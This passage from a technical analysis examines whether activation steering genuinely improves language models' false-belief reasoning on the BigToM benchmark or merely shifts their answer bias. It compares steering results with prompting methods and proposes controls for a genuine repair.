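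The next table applies the formulas to Zhu and colleagues' scores before and after steering along the joint-belief direction.

| Task and model | Joint accuracy | d′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief, Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.58 | 1.20 → 1.45 | 1.04 → 0.31 |
| Forward belief, DeepSeek-7B | 0.37 → 0.38 | 0.54 → 0.98 | 0.34 → −0.16 |
| Forward action, Mistral-7B | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.88 → 0.95 | 0.96 → 0.70 |
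| Forward action, DeepSeek-7B | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.69 → 0.93 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Backward belief, Mistral-7B | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.13 | 1.06 → 0.22 |
| Backward belief, DeepSeek-7B | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.36 → 0.51 | 0.18 → −0.16 |

Steering moved the bias towards the earlier state in all six cases. If it had changed only Mistral-7B's bias on forward belief and left d′ at 1.20, the model would have scored 0.82 on true beliefs and 0.61 on false beliefs, close to the actual 0.85 and 0.66. The shift alone would produce 28 of the 33 points gained on false beliefs. For DeepSeek-7B, it would produce 19 of the 27 points, but it would also lower true-belief accuracy to 0.54, and the actual accuracy fell only to 0.63.

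Mistral-7B's small rise in d′ is weak evidence of better belief tracking. With 100 stories in each version, the standard error of d′ is about 0.2. Adding a random vector raised d′ to 1.44, almost as much as adding the joint-belief direction did, because true-belief accuracy rose from 0.95 to 0.97. That is a difference of two answers, which has a large effect on z when accuracy is near 1.

Counting those 16 disputed answers as right removes most of the rise in d′, which then goes from 1.54 before steering to 1.59 after. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.88 on true beliefs and rises from 0.46 to 0.66 on false beliefs. The bias still falls from 0.87 to 0.38. This correction is incomplete because Zhu and colleagues didn't publish the 34 false-belief answers that stayed wrong under steering, and some of those may also have named the right belief next to the wrong letter.

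In DeepSeek-7B, d′ rose by 0.44 while joint accuracy stayed almost the same. Joint accuracy counts only the stories with both versions right, but d′ can rise even if that number doesn't, as long as fewer stories have both versions wrong. This is because d′ depends only on TB and FB, and TB + FB − 1 equals the share of stories with both versions right minus the share with both wrong. DeepSeek-7B got both versions wrong in 17 stories before steering and in one afterwards. Most of the 17 seem to have come from a preference for b), so much of the rise in d′ may reflect the loss of that preference.

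Mistral-7B shows the opposite mismatch on backward belief, where joint accuracy rose while d′ fell almost to zero. A shift towards one letter would produce this result if the letters match across versions in that task too. The − oracle direction (away from what is actually true) probably had a similar effect on DeepSeek-7B's forward belief answers. It gave the highest joint accuracy of any direction, 0.44, but a d′ of only 0.29, and the model got a third of the stories wrong in both versions.

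Llama-2-13B-chat is the best candidate for a repair, although Bortoletto and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength using the test stories. With their contrastive vector, the model's d′ on forward belief rose from 1.15 to 3.44. Weakening a preference for one letter can't have contributed much, since before steering it answered only 7% of the stories wrongly in both versions.

### A constant push and a sharp threshold

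Research on steering towards personality traits suggests how one fixed vector could produce a pure shift. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering as adding a constant to log-odds. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 0.5. They are positive if the answer is more likely than not and negative if it is less likely. In their account, steering with strength m has the same effect whatever the input:

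log-odds after steering = log-odds before steering + a·m

Here a is constant for a given vector and model. "Belief" in this paper means the model's confidence that a concept applies, such as a persona it should adopt. This is unrelated to what a character like Noor believes, so applying the account to BigToM is an analogy that needs to be tested separately.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered yes or no to whether it would make statements typical of a psychopath, a narcissist and other personas. The prompt included up to 128 examples of answers in character. Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence for the persona and steering as a change in the odds before any evidence. Their full formula is

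log-odds = a·m + b + γNʳ

where b is the starting point, N is the number of examples, and γ and r describe how fast the evidence accumulates (r is below 1, so each further example counts for less). Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and r is 0.5. Without steering, the persona becomes the likelier choice after 36 examples, since √36 is 6. If steering adds 3, it takes only 9. A modest push can therefore change the model's behaviour abruptly when the number of examples is between those two values.

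The formula, fitted to averages over many questions, predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. It failed when the steering was too strong. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Applied to Noor's story, the relevant log-odds are those of "almond milk" against "oat milk". Suppose they are +5 when she sees the swap and +1 when she misses it. The model has taken her point of view into account, since the two numbers differ by 4, but it favours almond milk so strongly that it gives that answer in both versions. A constant push towards oat milk then has these effects:

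| Push | Noor sees the swap | Noor misses the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5, almond milk | +1, almond milk | Only true belief right |
| −3 | +2, almond milk | −2, oat milk | Both right |
| −6 | −1, oat milk | −5, oat milk | Only false belief right |

The log-odds differ by 4 between the versions in every row, so the model never makes more use of what Noor saw, even though joint accuracy rises and then falls. If the log-odds were +2 in both versions, adding the same amount to both could not make both answers right.

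A higher joint accuracy therefore doesn't show whether steering repaired the model's answers or just shifted them towards one state. Mistral-7B may already have distinguished the two versions in many stories but favoured the facts too strongly, and steering may have corrected that bias. That would be a real improvement in its answers, but a vector that merely favoured the first state in the story could have had the same effect. DeepSeek-7B got 14 stories right in both versions before steering, then answered with the earlier state both times. In those stories, steering seems to have pushed the model too far towards the earlier state.

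The threshold is sharp for any single story because Zhu and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token. In the example, when Noor misses the swap, almond milk has a probability of 0.52 after a push of −0.9 and 0.48 after a push of −1.1, so the answer changes even though the probability hardly does. Accuracy over many stories rises more gradually because the threshold differs between stories.

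A direct test would measure the log-odds in the true-belief and false-belief versions of each story at several steering strengths. If the difference between the versions stays the same, steering only shifts the answers, whereas a difference that grows with steering strength would mean that the model makes more use of what the character saw. A fixed vector could increase the difference, because later layers may respond to it differently depending on the rest of the story. Zhu and colleagues report next-token probabilities for a false-belief question but not for its true-belief version, which the test also needs.

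### Prompting the model to take a perspective

Prompting produced a clearer repair than the joint-belief direction did, at least in one model. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a method that uses two separate prompts. The model first lists the events the character knows about, then answers the original question given only those events. In Noor's false-belief story, the first step should remove the swap, leaving only oat milk to choose.

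Wilf and colleagues report false-belief accuracy and overall accuracy on BigToM, averaged over forward belief and forward action. If half the questions were about true beliefs, the missing true-belief scores follow from those two figures. All scores are percentages:

| Model | False belief | True belief (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 47.5 → 70.5 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 41.3 → 61.8 | 62 → 54 |
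| GPT-3.5 | 41.0 → 70.5 | 92 → 93 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 → 92.0 | 96 → 98 |

In the two small Llama models, much of the gain on false beliefs was offset by losses on true beliefs, as it was with steering. GPT-3.5 gained nearly 30 points on false beliefs and lost nothing on true ones. Wilf and colleagues don't report its joint accuracy, but it must have been at most 41% before and at least 63% after. The model's d′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.0.

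Asking for both steps in a single prompt was much less effective. When people wrote the list of events the character knew about, the models came close to solving the tests. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to come from working out what the character knows.

No one has run SimToM and the joint-belief direction on the same model, so their gains can't be compared directly. SimToM requires an extra call to the model, which steering avoids. But SimToM needs no labelled stories for training and no access to the model's activations, and anyone can read the list of events to check why an answer went wrong.

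### Stating the belief in the text

A still simpler remedy is to write the character's belief into the prompt. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 BigToM questions about what a character will do next. The model tested, Jev, chooses among given options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. It answered 92.0% of the questions correctly without the belief in the prompt.

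When the researchers added the related question about the character's belief without answering it, accuracy rose to 98.0%. It was 97.5% when they also added Jev's own answer, and 97.0% when they added the opposite answer instead. These three scores differ by at most two questions, so adding the question was enough to raise accuracy, and the content of the stated belief made almost no difference.

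On another set of 200 questions, from the SimpleToM benchmark, the stated answer seemed to matter more. Accuracy rose from 65.0% to 80.5% with the question alone and to 88.5% with Jev's own answer. When Chung and colleagues replaced Jev's answer with a fixed "No" in every story, accuracy was again 88.5% and Jev made exactly the same choices. A constant answer therefore had the same effect as a prediction that seemed specific to each story, and a steering experiment has to rule out the same possibility.

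### Larger and newer models

Larger models tend to do better on false-belief tasks, though not reliably. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on stories in which someone moves an object while another character is present or absent. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as the next word. The BigToM steering experiments lack this kind of log-odds measurement.

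In 14 of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested, the answer depended reliably on whether the character had been present. Accuracy was about 8 points higher for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, scored 74.5%, which was higher than the larger OLMo 2 32B but lower than the human participants, who scored 82.7%. The models were tested by having them continue short stories, and the leading closed models were not included. Larger models can do far better on BigToM, as Llama-3.1-70B did without any intervention in Aoki and Kawahara's experiment.

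Trott and colleagues also found a shift that occurs without steering. The last sentence of each story said either that the character "thinks" the object is in some place or that the character looks for it there. Both people and models favoured the original location more when the sentence used "thinks", after controlling for whether the character had seen the move. On average, larger models were more accurate and showed this bias more strongly. Changing one verb could therefore raise false-belief accuracy without improving a model's grasp of what the character knows.

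The most recent BigToM scores come from Chung and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026:

| Model | BigToM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Jev | 89.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 |

These scores are averages over 1,200 questions, and the main results don't separate true beliefs from false ones. They shouldn't be read as the limit of current models, because the text-writing models had to return just an option label and the comparison leaves out the most capable models of 2026. GPT-4 had already done better on forward belief in 2023. Oddly, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scores higher than GPT-5.6-Luna, which suggests that the question format affects the ranking. BigToM has also been public since 2023, so any of these models may have been trained on it.

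### What a repair would have to show

Steering counts as repair only if it raises joint accuracy by more than a constant push towards one answer could. Researchers could test this by leaving the activations alone and adding a fixed bonus to the log-odds of whichever option describes the earlier state. They would choose the size of the bonus on training stories, as they would the layer and strength of a steering vector. If steering does no better than the bonus on new stories, there is no reason to think it improved belief tracking. To reveal any preference for one letter, each question should appear with its options in both orders, and the results should include the share of stories that the model gets wrong in both versions.

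The gain should also hold on templates that were not used to find the vector. Changing only the names and objects in BigToM's template would not be enough, because the earlier state would still come first in every story. Trott and colleagues varied which location their stories mentioned first and which last, independently of what the character saw. Stories built this way would distinguish a belief direction from one that favours the first state mentioned. They would also provide a larger sample. Halving the standard error of d′ to 0.1 would take about 400 stories in each version, twice the number of filled templates in BigToM.

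Answers to the control questions, such as what is really in the pitcher, should stay the same.

The last comparison is with prompting on the same model and stories, including a prompt that only adds the related belief question. A vector that improves answers no more than a prompt does could still be useful for studying how a model represents beliefs. To be worth using to improve answers, it would need some other advantage over the prompt, such as speed.
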